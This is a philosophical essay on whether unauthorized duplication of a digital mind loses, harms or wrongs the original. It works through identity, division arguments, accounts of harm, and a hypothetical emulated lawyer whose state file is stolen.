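# Harms to an original digital mind from its unauthorized duplication

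## What it means to copy a digital mind, and how a loss differs from a wrong

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer. The literature discusses two kinds. To make an emulation (also called an upload, or an em), technicians scan a human brain's structure in fine detail, and a computer runs a model that works the way the brain worked. Engineers build or train an artificial system without starting from a particular brain. Definitions of "digital mind" vary. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of expert forecasts, includes any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) uses traits that an outsider can observe, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn. From here on, "digital mind" means one with interests, because these are what matter for the ethics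 of copying. Things can go well or badly for such a mind, and this counts morally.

Copying software usually leaves the original in place, so someone with access to a digital mind's computer could duplicate the mind without asking, and perhaps without its noticing. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) warned that pirates who got hold of a single copy of an upload could make millions more and torture them into slave labour. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) list involuntary copying with imprisonment, mistreatment and murder among the things that could happen to a digital mind unseen inside a computer, and they liken the piracy of such minds to kidnapping and human trafficking. Those comparisons fit the copy better than the original, because the copy is under a stranger's control while the original remains where it was, with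 all its memories. Whether anything bad has happened to the original and whether anyone has wronged it are separate questions that can have different answers.

### From one running mind to two

Copying proceeds in steps, and a copier can stop after any of them. A running mind has a state at each moment. In an emulation, this is the condition of every modelled part of the brain and of the connections between the parts. Hanson supposed that uploads would have extra wiring to let a machine cheaply "read out" this state and write it into another brain. Reading it out produces a state file, the complete record of the mind at one moment. Nobody new exists yet, and the stored file has no experiences. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher Chalmers (2014) describes the same gap between recording a mind and running it for biological brains. In what he calls delayed uploading, the brain is scanned first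 and the upload is activated later.

Whoever holds the file may search it for something like a password or a memory without running it. How much they find depends on how well anyone understands the way the mind stores information. Hanson's uploads are made by engineers who can model small pieces of brain but know little about the organisation above that level. He compares the work to porting a program to a new machine without understanding what the program does. A thief might be unable to find a particular memory by inspecting such a file, and it would be easier to run the mind and ask what it knows. Other designs could be easier to read. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, observe that an agent built around a language model holds its autobiographical memory mainly in an external store and in its current working text, so someone could read its past simply by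 opening the right file.

The second mind begins when someone runs the file. At first the two minds have the same memories and character, and then, as Hanson says, they diverge as their experiences differ. Even while they are alike, they count morally as two minds. Yoshizawa and Kanai hold that two such copies begin as the same self, in the technical sense that the same self-related contents play the same roles in each, but that each is a separate candidate for welfare. Bostrom and Shulman go further, arguing that two runs of one program contain twice as much conscious experience as one run, even if the runs never differ. But the original has normally started to diverge before the file is run, because it goes on living while the file stays unchanged. Someone who runs a five-year-old file wakes a mind whose knowledge and feelings about others are five years out of date.

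Storing, reading and running a copy are separate acts, and a reasonable person might permit one and forbid the others. Hanson expected uploads to keep backups in case they were destroyed. An upload might pay a company to store its state file, forbid the staff to read it, and allow them to run it only if the original permanently stopped running. An employee who ran the file before then would break that agreement, even though the company had obtained the file with the upload's consent.

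A full copy also differs from a digital duplicate, which is a partial imitation of a real person, such as a chatbot trained on that person's writings. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may convincingly reproduce the diarist's style and opinions. But if someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible one, because a diary holds far less information than the diarist's brain. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. So a duplicate might pass for someone in correspondence, but it has no access to a secret that the person never revealed. The distinction is not absolute, since Bostrom and Shulman imagine an AI that infers a person's inner thoughts from public behaviour so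 accurately that it violates privacy "merely by thinking". The phrase "digital twin" can refer to something even less like a full copy. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), a Stanford team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, and such a model would not be a copy of any of them.

No one has come close to emulating a human brain. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped down to single synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. Researchers have not even managed to emulate the brain activity of the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans*, whose wiring diagram is complete, as the doctoral student Davy Deng remarks in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should)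 consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*. People routinely copy AI systems, however. Shiller points out that one model on one cluster of chips might supply the conversation of a hundred different virtual friends. It is unsettled whether any of these systems has interests. Shiller thinks that current ones matter morally only if most mainstream theories are mistaken or the systems meet the theories' requirements in some way that is not obvious. Yoshizawa and Kanai would treat systems with well-developed memories and commitments as candidates for moral concern, though they take seriously the opposing view that only a being that can feel has welfare. The 67 experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed in early 2025 gave a median probability of 20 per cent that a computer with subjective experience would exist by 2030, and 50 per cent by 2050, but the sample probably leaned towards people who already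 took the prospect seriously. We can still examine the ethics of copying by supposing that some digital mind has interests and asking what unauthorized duplication does to them.

### Which mind is the original

Calling one mind the original and the other the copy is less straightforward than it sounds, because both remember the same past. Each recalls the same wedding and the same morning before the copying, and each could sincerely say that it was here first.

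Chalmers imagines a man called Dave whose brain technicians upload without destroying it. BioDave, in the old body, will naturally regard himself as the original and DigiDave as a branch, and most people would agree that Dave's possessions and friends go with BioDave. That judgement is easy to support when only one of the two is biological, but this difference disappears when both minds run as software. Goldwater's *Uploads, Faxes, and You* (2021) gives a reason to doubt that anything else could then single out an original. A painting has an original and its reproductions are mere copies, whereas any printed copy of a novel is as much the book as any other. Goldwater argues that a mind can survive uploading only if minds are like novels, bodies of information that many objects can carry. In that case every digital copy of a person would have an equal claim to be that person, "regardless of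 which came first". Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, object to how people use the word "copy". It can describe a technical operation on data or imply that the person failed to come across, and people slide from the first meaning to the second. Wiley and Koene think that duplication alone leaves the question of identity open.

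Here, the original is the mind that was running before the copying and that keeps running in the same place with the same legal history. The copy is a second mind started from the original's recorded state, with the same memories and character up to that moment. The copier is the person or organization that makes or runs the copy without the original's consent. Legal history probably matters more than place in identifying the original, because an emulation might travel, as Hanson expected, by transmitting its state and resuming elsewhere, and it would keep its name, marriage and contracts when it did.

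These definitions identify a mind by its position. They do not settle which of the two, if either, is the earlier person. Philosophers call this puzzle division, and it supplies one argument that copying takes nothing from the original. The definitions also do not give the copy a lower moral status. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functioning and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however each came into existence. Still, a person's view of identity may affect what they fear. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, a 2025 survey of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival, raises the worry that one's mind might run on a system controlled by somebody who does not care about its interests. This worry may be stronger for people who believe that the emulated mind would be them.

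### Loss, harm and wrong

A loss is being worse off in some respect, regardless of cause or fault. A harm is a setback to a person's interests, the things they have a stake in, such as health, money, a marriage or a long project. A wrong is a breach of a duty owed to a particular person, who then has a complaint against whoever breached it. The three are easy to confuse because they often occur together, as in a burglary.

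Suppose two people apply for a job and the better candidate gets it. The other is worse off than if her rival had not applied, and if she had built her plans around the job, she has also been harmed, because her interests have been set back. But neither the winner nor the employer, who owed her a fair hearing and gave her one, has wronged her. Now suppose a man promises his sister that he will stay home on Saturday to receive a parcel for her, but goes fishing instead. The parcel happens to come on Monday, when she is home herself. His broken promise is a harmless wrong, meaning one that sets back none of the victim's interests. She may still reasonably be annoyed with him, because he did not do what he owed her.

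A loss can also occur without harm. If a bakery closes on a street where a woman lives but never buys bread, she has one fewer shop to choose from, but she isn't harmed because she had no stake in it. Harm without loss is harder to find, and whether it exists depends on what "worse off" means. Someone might campaign for years to save a wood, then emigrate and never learn that a developer has felled it. What she worked for has failed, but her health, finances and peace of mind are unaffected. Some would say she has been harmed without being worse off, while others would say she has been both harmed and made worse off, or neither. Theories of harm disagree about such cases, and an original who never learns of its copy may be in much the same position.

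A wrong, unlike a loss, always has a particular victim. If a careless driver breaks a cellist's arm, the other members of the quartet may lose a season's fees, which harms them. The cellist has a complaint against the driver, but the others have one only if the driver owed them a duty as well. Copying produces many similar situations. Once the copy is running, the copier may have wronged either mind or both, and one mind can suffer from what happens to the other without having a complaint of its own.

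The two minds' interests can also conflict from the moment of copying. Yoshizawa and Kanai understand interests as conditions that advance or frustrate a system's own projects, evaluations and commitments, and they conclude that two minds with the same contents have the same interests. At the instant of copying, that is right in the sense that both want the same things, but they may not both be able to have them. If each wants to be the one who comes home to a certain spouse, for example, only one of them can be.

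### The case of Mara

Hanson's example of a working upload is a contract lawyer. If somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, she may well accept if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. For simplicity, Hanson assumes that the original keeps her unique possessions, her spouse and her job, while the copy starts from scratch.

Mara is an emulated contract lawyer too, but no one has made her an offer. She has a spouse, one job, savings of 300,000 and a secret she has told no one. One night an intruder breaks into the computer she runs on, copies her state to a file and takes the file. The intruder doesn't delete or alter anything, and Mara goes to work the next morning as usual. The story can continue in five ways.

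1. The intruder stores the file and never runs it.
2. The intruder runs the file and questions the copy, which knows everything that Mara knew that night, including the secret.
3. The intruder runs the file and hires the copy out as labour, drafting contracts for paying clients.
4. The intruder runs the file and releases the copy, which believes that it is Mara. It expects to go home to her spouse, sit down at her desk and draw on the 300,000.
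5. The intruder runs the file and mistreats the copy. Hanson noted that someone could torture an upload without leaving any direct physical evidence, so Mara may never hear of it.

The intruder takes the file in the same way each time, so any difference in what Mara has suffered must come from how the intruder uses it. If the file stays on the disk, no second mind exists and nobody has learnt anything about her, so any complaint she has must rest on the taking, the keeping and the risk that someone will one day run the file. If the intruder hires the copy out and it wins clients from her, she resembles the disappointed applicant, except that this rival exists only because of a theft. The case of the released copy is harder to classify, because the copy acts in good faith. It remembers the marriage, the desk and the money as its own, and it never agreed to start from scratch.

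## The view that copying takes nothing from the original

In all five versions of Mara's story, the intruder leaves her memories, her character and the process that runs her untouched. A plumber whose van is stolen can't drive it to work, because the thief has it. Information, however, can be in two places at once, so the intruder can hold a complete record of Mara's state while she still has the state itself. This suggests the simple view that unauthorized copying takes nothing from the original, who therefore has nothing to complain about.

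A story in Derek Parfit's *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters* seems to support this view. A traveller often goes to Mars by teletransporter. A scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in his body and destroys the body, and a machine on Mars uses new matter to build a replica with all his memories. One day he presses the button, finds himself still in the cubicle and tells the attendant that the machine isn't working. In fact, a new type of scanner has recorded him without destroying him. There will soon be a replica on Mars, but he could not have known this from his own experience.

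Copying comes closer to theft when information is valuable mainly because few people have it. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a group of copies might earn their living from the intellectual property they embody, and that a single act of digital piracy could destroy its value. The victims would still know everything they knew before, but they would lose customers. A defender of the view can blame that loss on the people who run and sell the pirated copies, since Mara would keep her customers if the intruder left her file unused on a disk.

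### Whether a copy could end the original

A more serious charge against the copier is that running a second mind might end the first. A well-known account of personal identity implies this. It says that a later person is the same as an earlier one if overlapping chains of memory, intention and character connect them, and if this psychological continuity has the right kind of cause. But two later people could both be continuous with one earlier person. They can't both be that person, because then they would be the same person as each other. So the account adds that a later person is the earlier one only if nobody else is also continuous with the earlier one.

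In Parfit's example, the traveller's replica wakes up on Mars and, by this account, is the traveller. Later, scientists on Io, a moon of Jupiter, use the same recording to make another replica. At that moment the traveller ceases to exist and somebody new is living in his body on Mars, though the people around him notice no change. By the same rule, the intruder could end Mara's existence by running a file on a machine she has never heard of. The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the rule for this sort of reason, since whether someone survives surely can't depend on what happens to somebody else millions of miles away. Parfit asked instead whether ceasing to exist in this way would be bad, and answered with a case of division.

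He imagines being one of three identical triplets. An accident ruins his body and his brothers' brains, and surgeons put half of his brain into each brother's body. Both people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. The argument that Parfit (1993), in *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, draws from the case has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The person who divides is not identical to both of the people who result.
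2. His relation to each of them contains everything that matters in survival.
3. Therefore identity is not what matters in survival.

"What matters" here is whatever makes a prospect about as good as ordinary survival for the person who faces it.

The first premise follows from the logic of identity. The two people could live at opposite ends of the Earth and, years later, play tennis without recognizing each other. If the earlier person were identical to both, he would be playing against himself. Parfit thought the question of which one he would be was empty. He compared it to asking whether the French Socialist Party survived its split in 1881, because someone who knows all about the two new parties has nothing left to find out.

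The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which Parfit builds up to gradually. A person would survive if surgeons moved his whole brain into a new body. People have survived the loss of one hemisphere, so he would also survive if surgeons moved half of his brain and destroyed the rest. If they successfully transplanted the other half too, his relation to the first recipient would not change, so if that relation contained what matters before, it still would. The same is true of the second recipient. Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, compares someone who regards division as death to a man who hears of a drug that would double his years of life and regards taking it as death. Division also provides extra years, but they run side by side.

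Speaks (2018) makes the same point in *Personal identity and division* with a choice between operations. Only a half-brain transplant can save a patient, and each half has a 60 per cent chance of success. If the surgeons transplant both halves, the chance that at least one transplant succeeds is 84 per cent, but the chance that exactly one does is 48 per cent. Someone who cares only about identity should choose a single transplant, because a double success would leave nobody identical to the patient, and 60 per cent is better than 48. Speaks thinks it obvious that the patient should have both.

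Applying this to a state file takes a further step. In Parfit's case each recipient gets half of the brain, whereas the intruder's copy gets none of Mara's hardware. Parfit acknowledged that the division argument does not settle whether continuity needs its normal cause, which for humans is the survival of enough of the brain. He believed any cause would do, but defended that claim separately. The step is easier for digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman hold that "teleportation" from one computer to another can satisfy a mind's interest in survival. Suppose Mara changes machines by sending her state to the new one and deleting the old process. If that gives her what matters in survival, it would still do so if someone forgot to delete the old process. So even if the rule against second continuers is correct, the intruder has ended Mara only in a sense she has little reason to mind.

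### Whether an extra continuer is a gain

Gustafsson and Kosonen (2022) go further in *Do Lefty and Righty Matter More Than Lefty Alone?*, arguing that dividing is better for a person than surviving in the ordinary way, provided that both resulting people have good lives.

Suppose a person's brain is divided and only Lefty, who has the left half, wakes up and lives for 40 years. Now suppose Righty also wakes up and lives for 20. If Righty had been the only one to wake up, those 20 years would have been good for the person who divided, because they are better than death. Lefty's existence doesn't change that person's relation to Righty, so adding Righty leaves the outcome at least as good. Extending Righty's life to 40 years is better for Righty and no worse for Lefty, so it is better for the person who divided. Two continuers with good lives are therefore better than one, other things being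 equal. Gustafsson and Kosonen add that this makes uploading more attractive, since digital people could split easily and repeatedly.

By this reasoning, an intruder who runs Mara's file and gives the copy a pleasant life has done her a favour. But Gustafsson and Kosonen mention that the philosopher Ross has proposed a matching principle for bad lives. If a happy copy is good for Mara, a copy that the intruder tortures should be bad for her. So anyone who counts extra continuers as gains has to give up the claim that copying never makes the original worse off.

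It is also unclear who receives the gain. The argument concerns a person who is about to divide and has both lives ahead, but after the division neither of the two has the other's life ahead. Parfit says that psychological continuity runs in only one direction in time, so the branches are not continuous with each other, and Gustafsson and Kosonen think that Lefty's relation to Righty's future does not contain what matters. (*Fission, sameness, and survival* argues against Parfit that his relation does hold across branches, and that this creates trouble for his account of survival.) Mara had two futures ahead of her when the intruder copied her state. The woman who goes to work the next morning has only one, and she can't look forward to the copy's good years or feel its bad ones.

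### The traveller who stays behind

In a thought experiment in *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), a replica does little for the person it was copied from. The scanner that copies a traveller also damages his heart, and he will probably die within days. He talks by video link to his replica, who has forty years to live and promises to take his place with his family and finish his book. This consoles him only a little. The replica feels nothing when the traveller pinches himself, and it will feel nothing when his heart fails. Parfit grants that once the two lives overlap, it makes a real difference which of them feels a given pain.

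Parfit still concluded that the traveller's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival. In *A Response*, Parfit (1987) admitted that he would find this hard to believe, and that most people would think the prospect nearly as bad as ordinary death. He also argued that if having a replica is as good as ordinary survival, then ordinary survival is no better than having a replica, and people who fear death fear losing something they never had.

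Parfit tried to make the conclusion easier to accept with an example that Speaks quotes. After taking some sleeping pills, a person stays awake for an hour but later remembers nothing of the second half. During that half-hour, he is on a branch that is about to end. If he solves a practical problem then, he has to leave himself a letter about it, as though writing to somebody else. Speaks observes that people don't find the idea of taking such a pill terrifying.

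The comparison seems fair when the original dies soon after being copied. The traveller has a few days left, so the replica will miss little of his life. But Mara may live for decades after the intrusion. If she dies twenty years later, a mind started from the old file will have none of her memories from those years and won't know what she was planning. Parfit holds that the psychological connections that matter come in degrees, and many of them would be missing by then, so a stolen copy would be a poor safeguard against her death.

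However, the traveller's story supports a complaint about copying less than it first appears to. He is dying because the scanner damaged his heart, and he would be dying even if the machine on Mars had failed to build the copy. If the scanner had not damaged his heart, he would have lost only an afternoon.

### Better than death is a low standard

Parfit was arguing against people who think that division is as bad as death, or nearly so. Something can be far better than death and still be bad, as losing a leg is. Parfit allowed that division might be somewhat worse than ordinary survival, because it "brings too much". For example, living in the same world as someone exactly like oneself might be unpleasantly uncanny. He also noted that the philosopher Peter Unger would regret the "loss of focus" that division brings. A person can even accept that identity is not what matters and still hold,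 as Savage (2018) does in *What Matters in Survival*, that what matters is preserved only when there is a single continuer.

Gustafsson and Kosonen compare division with ordinary survival, but they stipulate how well Lefty's and Righty's lives go, and they make Lefty's life equally good with or without Righty. Their comparison therefore leaves out any way in which having a duplicate might make Lefty's life worse. They also recognize that the two might face each other in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Their argument may well show that two good lives are better than one, but it can't show that creating the second life leaves the first as good as it was.

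### Copies a mind chose and copies it refused

Some minds might welcome being copied, despite the possible harms. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a society of emulations, Hanson (2016) expects that some emulations would let anyone copy and run them. He imagines "open-source" lovers, who would give every emulation at least one attractive potential partner. A stranger who runs a copy of such a mind is doing what it wanted. But Hanson expects most emulations to fear mind theft, which could expose their secrets and cost them their investments, in addition to the torture and slavery he had warned of earlier. He also thinks that emulations who can veto copies would feel a stronger ownership of their existence.

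A mind eager for strangers to run it may still set conditions. *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a work of fiction, is a guide for people who want to run an uploaded man called LoadBear. He wants this at least as much as they do, but they are supposed to get his permission before adjusting his mind. His terms also cover any new version of him they build from the raw data.

Minds like these are evidence that having copies need not be bad for a mind that wants them, but they are little evidence about a mind that refused. Bostrom and Shulman similarly say that moving a mind between computers need not be objectionable "if consensual", but they count involuntary copying as an abuse.

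Choice may also affect whether a copy benefits the original. Parfit thought that division could be better than ordinary survival for someone who badly wanted both to write novels and to do philosophy. Each of the resulting people could take up one career and be glad of the other's success. But this person has to know about the division in advance. Parfit describes someone who plans, before the operation, to continue his present career as one of the resulting people and to try something new as the other. Mara couldn't make such plans because she didn't know that anyone was going to copy her.

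*Asymmetric personal identity* (Sider 2018) describes Daytime Mitty, who leads a dull suburban life and dreams of fighting crime. Every night, Nighttime Mitty gets up in the same body and actually fights crime. He remembers the days, but Daytime Mitty remembers nothing of the nights. Sider judges that these adventures do Daytime Mitty no good at all. Memory of an earlier person gives a later person a reason to identify with the earlier one, but it doesn't give the earlier person a reason to identify with the later one. That requires something else, such as being able to anticipate the later experiences or form intentions about them. Mara could do neither with her copy's experiences. Her case differs from Mitty's, since Sider's judgement depends partly on the nights recurring, but if the judgement carries over, even a happy secret copy is no gain to her.

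The existence of a copy isn't obviously a loss to Mara either. If the intruder runs the file on a distant machine, where the copy lives contentedly, keeps her secret and never has contact with anyone she knows, her marriage, job and savings are unchanged. Anyone who thinks her life is now going worse has to name something she had before and lacks now, and she still has her memories and her running process. So the existence of a copy need not by itself lower the original's welfare. But the intruder has still taken her exclusive possession of her own state, which may have been useful to her because she has a secret she has told no one.

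## The view that copying wrongs the original only when it causes harm

While only Mara had her state, she was protected from whatever other people might do with a copy of it. If the intruder takes the file and nobody ever uses it, she has lost that protection but nothing else has happened to her. This suggests a more moderate view than the one that copying takes nothing, on which the original has a complaint only if the copying goes on to harm her. Similarly, lighting a match wrongs the neighbours only if something of theirs burns.

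### From Mill's principle to Feinberg's account of harm

The view has its roots in liberal political philosophy. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce someone against his will only to prevent harm to others. Because this harm principle limits only coercion, a person could accept it and still believe that people often wrong each other without causing harm, in ways the law should leave alone. Edwards (2015), in *Harm Principles*, sketches an argument that would connect the two ideas. Its premises are that the state may impose a legal duty on someone only if breaking it would give another person a grievance, and that nobody has a grievance against conduct that neither harms her nor risks harming her. Edwards does not defend the argument, but its second premise is the harm-based view of wrongs, extended to cover risk.

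The philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm and Self-Interest*, understands harm as a setback to interests and distinguishes two kinds of interest. Welfare interests are interests in what a person needs whatever her goals are, such as health and enough money. Ulterior interests are interests in long-range goals, such as raising a family or writing a book. Wanting something isn't enough to create an interest in it. A football fan who has no money on the match may badly want his team to win, but a defeat disappoints him without harming him.

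Mara's savings are among her welfare interests, and her career and marriage are among her ulterior interests. If she merely dislikes the thought of a stranger having her file, she may, like the fan, have a want but no stake. But Feinberg allows that a deep and stable want can create a stake if the person can reasonably hope to fulfil it and her own efforts make a difference. An emulation that has spent years guarding its state might meet that standard.

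Feinberg later decided that the harm principle needed a narrower sense of "harm", and Stephen Perry (2003) sets out its conditions in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*. In this sense, one person harms another if he adversely affects her interests, violates her right, has no justification or excuse, and either intends the bad result or is reckless or negligent about it. Perry objects that someone who damages another person's interests has harmed her even if he was not at fault, and that fault matters to blame and liability instead. On Perry's usage, Feinberg's conditions describe a harm that is also a wrong. The harm-based view requires both before Mara has a complaint.

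### Measuring the harm

To decide whether an act has set someone back, we have to compare her position with some other position. The best-known proposal is the counterfactual comparative account, which compares it with what would have happened otherwise. As Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states it, an event is harmful overall if the person is better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur, meaning the one that differs as little as possible from the actual world. With the amount of harm included, the account is:

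harm = (how well her life would have gone without the act) − (how well it goes with the act)

A negative result is a benefit. In *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, Peet and Pitcovski (2022) argue that if physical processes are chancy, there may be no definite answer about what would have happened, and the value of any event could range from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. They think the account can avoid this only by ignoring freakish possibilities. The examples below ignore them and use money as a rough stand-in for well-being.

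If the intruder stores Mara's file and it stays where it is, the harm is zero. If he questions the copy out of curiosity, learns her secret and tells nobody, the harm is also zero, unless a stranger knowing it is bad for her in itself. If he uses the secret to blackmail her for 50,000, the harm is 50,000. A copy that drafts contracts for clients Mara would never have met costs her nothing, but one that attracts clients who would have paid her 40,000 costs her that amount. A released copy might go to the bank in good faith and spend 120,000 of the 300,000 before anyone realizes there are two of them. If the bank's staff stop it at the counter, Mara loses an afternoon. If the intruder tortures the copy and Mara never hears about it, the harm to her is zero, however much the copy suffers.

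On this account, Mara's complaint depends almost entirely on what someone, not necessarily the thief, does with the file after the theft. Suppose the thief sells the file to a buyer, who releases the copy. Mara would have kept her 120,000 if the theft, the sale or the release had not happened, so each counts as a harm of 120,000, although she lost the money only once. Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, lists this multiplication of harms among five serious objections to the account. It seems a fairly mild one, because each figure is just the amount Mara would have kept without that particular act, and nobody has to add the figures together.

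Hanson expects emulations to fear four things from mind theft: torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. Mara might reasonably fear torture and slavery beforehand, but the copy would be the one to suffer them. Exposed secrets and lost investments can harm her directly, since she has the reputation, the spouse and the savings. If she paid for years of legal training expecting to earn the money back, a pirated copy could also reduce her return. Hanson thinks wages among emulations would be so low that owning slaves would bring little profit. If so, a thief who wants money may do better by exploiting the original's secrets and bank accounts, which are the uses of a copy most likely to harm the original.

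### Whether the risk of misuse is a harm

Suppose the intruder only stores the file, but there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody will use it in a way that costs Mara 500,000. Her expected loss is 0.01 × 500,000 = 5,000. If intruders took such files from a thousand originals, about ten would lose 500,000 each and the other 990 or so would lose nothing. The 5,000 is an average that nobody loses. Suppose Mara is among those who lose nothing, and she never learns of the theft.

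Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, argues that a risk like this does not harm anyone. In one of Rowe's examples, a machine will draw one of twenty lottery balls and fire a gun at an unsuspecting man on a park bench if the ball is number 13. Suppose that a perfect predictor knows that number 13 will not come up. A guardian of the man's interests who also knew this would pay nothing to remove the risk, so the risk alone does not make him worse off. Similarly, a guardian who knew that nobody would ever misuse Mara's file would pay nothing to delete it. A guardian who didn't know might sensibly pay up to 5,000. That figure is a good guide to what precautions are worth beforehand, but it does not accurately measure what has happened to Mara.

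Rowe's opponents look for an interest that the risk sets back. Finkelstein says that people prefer not to be at risk, and that thwarting this preference harms them. Oberdiek says that a risk can take away safe options, just as a trap laid on a path stops a walker from using the path safely. Rowe replies that a probability can't remove an option the way a trap does. A stolen file is more like the trap than a mere probability is, because it exists and might contain passwords that Mara still uses. But if nobody will ever open it, those passwords are as safe as before. Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends the view that unwanted risks can harm people, but acknowledges that this view is widely unpopular.

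In the law of negligence, a claimant gets nothing for mere exposure to a risk, even a foreseeable and unreasonable one. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2023) challenges this rule. Once Mara discovers the theft, however, she may suffer ordinary harms, such as sleeping badly or spending 3,000 on new security. Rowe treats fear and anxiety as harms distinct from the risk, and under the formula they count along with the expense.

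If Rowe is right, defenders of the harm-based view must decide whether the intruder wrongs Mara when the file never causes trouble. They could say that he does not. But Rowe also describes a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian, and thinks it plausible that she wrongs him even though he never notices. Defenders could instead adopt the wording in Edwards's argument, so that either harm or a risk of harm can ground a complaint. Smith (2024) writes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* that many philosophers accept a right against being put at risk by others. The broader wording would give Mara a complaint from the first night, which seems more plausible. However, it gives up the claim that only actual harm can wrong her, and it still gives her no complaint if the intruder has locked the file so securely that nobody, including him, can ever open it.

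### If another thief would have copied her anyway

Suppose that two thieves, working separately, choose the same night to copy Mara. The first copies her and releases the copy, which spends 120,000 and leaves Mara with 180,000. The second turns back on finding somebody already inside the machine, but would otherwise have done exactly the same. Mara would therefore have had 180,000 even if the first thief had stayed at home, so by the formula he has not harmed her. The second thief hasn't done anything to her. Apparently nobody has harmed Mara, even though she has lost 120,000. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect.

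Hanna replies by distinguishing overall harm from harm in one respect. Life-saving surgery harms a patient in one respect, because it is invasive, but benefits her overall. Hanna also considers a man who dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack need not be harmful overall, but it is harmful in one respect, because it belongs to a group of events that together deprive him of his future. The same reasoning suggests that the first theft harms Mara in one respect. If this is enough to give her a complaint, the objection to the harm-based view fails.

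Hanna changes the comparison when the worse alternative is another free act by the same person. In his example, Knight chokes a philosopher but would otherwise have dismembered him. Under the formula, the choking benefits the philosopher. Hanna instead asks how the philosopher would have fared if Knight had not tried to hurt him. So an intruder who set out to ruin Mara and exposed her secret can't excuse himself by saying he would otherwise have deleted her. This revision doesn't help with the two thieves, since the second thief would still have come if the first had wished Mara no harm.

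A note in *Harm Principles* describes a proposal by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson that does cover them. The proposal compares the victim's position with the one that the harmful act itself keeps her from occupying. By spending the 120,000, the copy keeps Mara from having 300,000. Something other than the spending turned the second thief away, so his plans are left out of the comparison and the harm is 120,000.

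Perry would compare Mara's position with her position before the theft, which also gives 120,000. But a before-and-after comparison can miss gains that somebody prevents. Feinberg imagines kidnappers who stop a woman from entering a beauty contest in which she would have won a million dollars. He says she is no worse off than before they took her, yet they have plainly harmed her. A copy that signs a contract Mara was about to win would raise the same problem. Thieme's *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, a newer repair, gives priority to the alternatives relevant to the choice at hand. Since several of these proposals find at least some harm in the first theft, preemption seems to count against the simple formula more than against the idea that wrongs require harm.

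### Copying that leaves her better off

Feinberg discusses a taxi driver whose carelessness breaks a passenger's leg. The passenger misses his flight, and the plane crashes, killing everyone aboard. Feinberg says the driver harmed the passenger during the interval before the crash, when he was worse off than he would have been without the injury. He adds that the driver should also be held responsible for the injury after the crash, since only a fluke made the interval so short. Perry replies that the comparison should include everything that would have happened without the injury, including the passenger's death.

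An intrusion could turn out just as luckily. Suppose that investigators tracing Mara's stolen file discover that her bookkeeper has been embezzling and recover 80,000. She has spent 3,000 on new security, so she is 77,000 better off. By Hanna's distinction, the intruder has still harmed her in one respect, and she can complain about the 3,000. But if she had spent nothing and felt no distress, it is hard to find any respect in which he harmed her. In a note to *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming* (1986), Feinberg suggests comparing the victim's position with how she would have fared if the other person had acted as he should. That comparison doesn't show that Mara was harmed, because the intruder should have stayed out, and then nobody would have caught the bookkeeper. A defender of the harm-based view can call the intruder reckless or malicious but must also say that,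 by luck, he did not wrong her. This will not satisfy anyone who thinks Mara is entitled to be angry about the intrusion itself.

### Losses that wrong nobody

Mill recognized that people can hurt others without violating their rights, as in fair competition, so the harm-based view needs a way to tell which harms are wrongs. Suppose Mara, a lawyer, loses 40,000 in fees to her unauthorized copy one year and the same amount to a newly qualified lawyer the next. The harm is the same in both years, but only the first loss looks like the result of a wrong.

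Feinberg thought that an unjustified and unexcused act violates a person's right whenever it damages her interests. But the law school that trained the new lawyer also knowingly produced a rival for Mara, and she can't reasonably demand that it justify doing so. The intruder differs from the school because he made a rival by copying her without her consent. If that difference makes the loss he caused a wrong, Mara seems to have a right against the copying itself, and it would be strange for her to have that right only when a breach costs her money. A defender might compare the intruder to someone who keeps a tiger, who does his neighbours no wrong while it stays in its cage but is responsible for whatever it does if it gets out. The comparison is imperfect because the keeper did not take the tiger from his neighbours.

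## The view that copying without consent is a wrong even when nothing is lost

If Mara has a right against the copying itself, the intruder wronged her on the night he copied her file, whether or not she ever loses anything as a result. The best-known argument for rights of this kind comes from a dispute about the limits of the criminal law.

### The nap in someone else's bed

In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein (2006) attacks Mill's harm principle with a story about a stranger who enters your home without permission, naps in your bed and leaves. The stranger damages nothing, nobody ever finds out, and the visit has no other effects. Ripstein thinks the stranger has wronged you, even though he has not harmed you on any plausible account of harm, and that any plausible liberalism would let the law forbid the visit. Ripstein would therefore replace the harm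 principle with a "sovereignty principle", named after Mill's remark that each individual is sovereign "over his body and mind".

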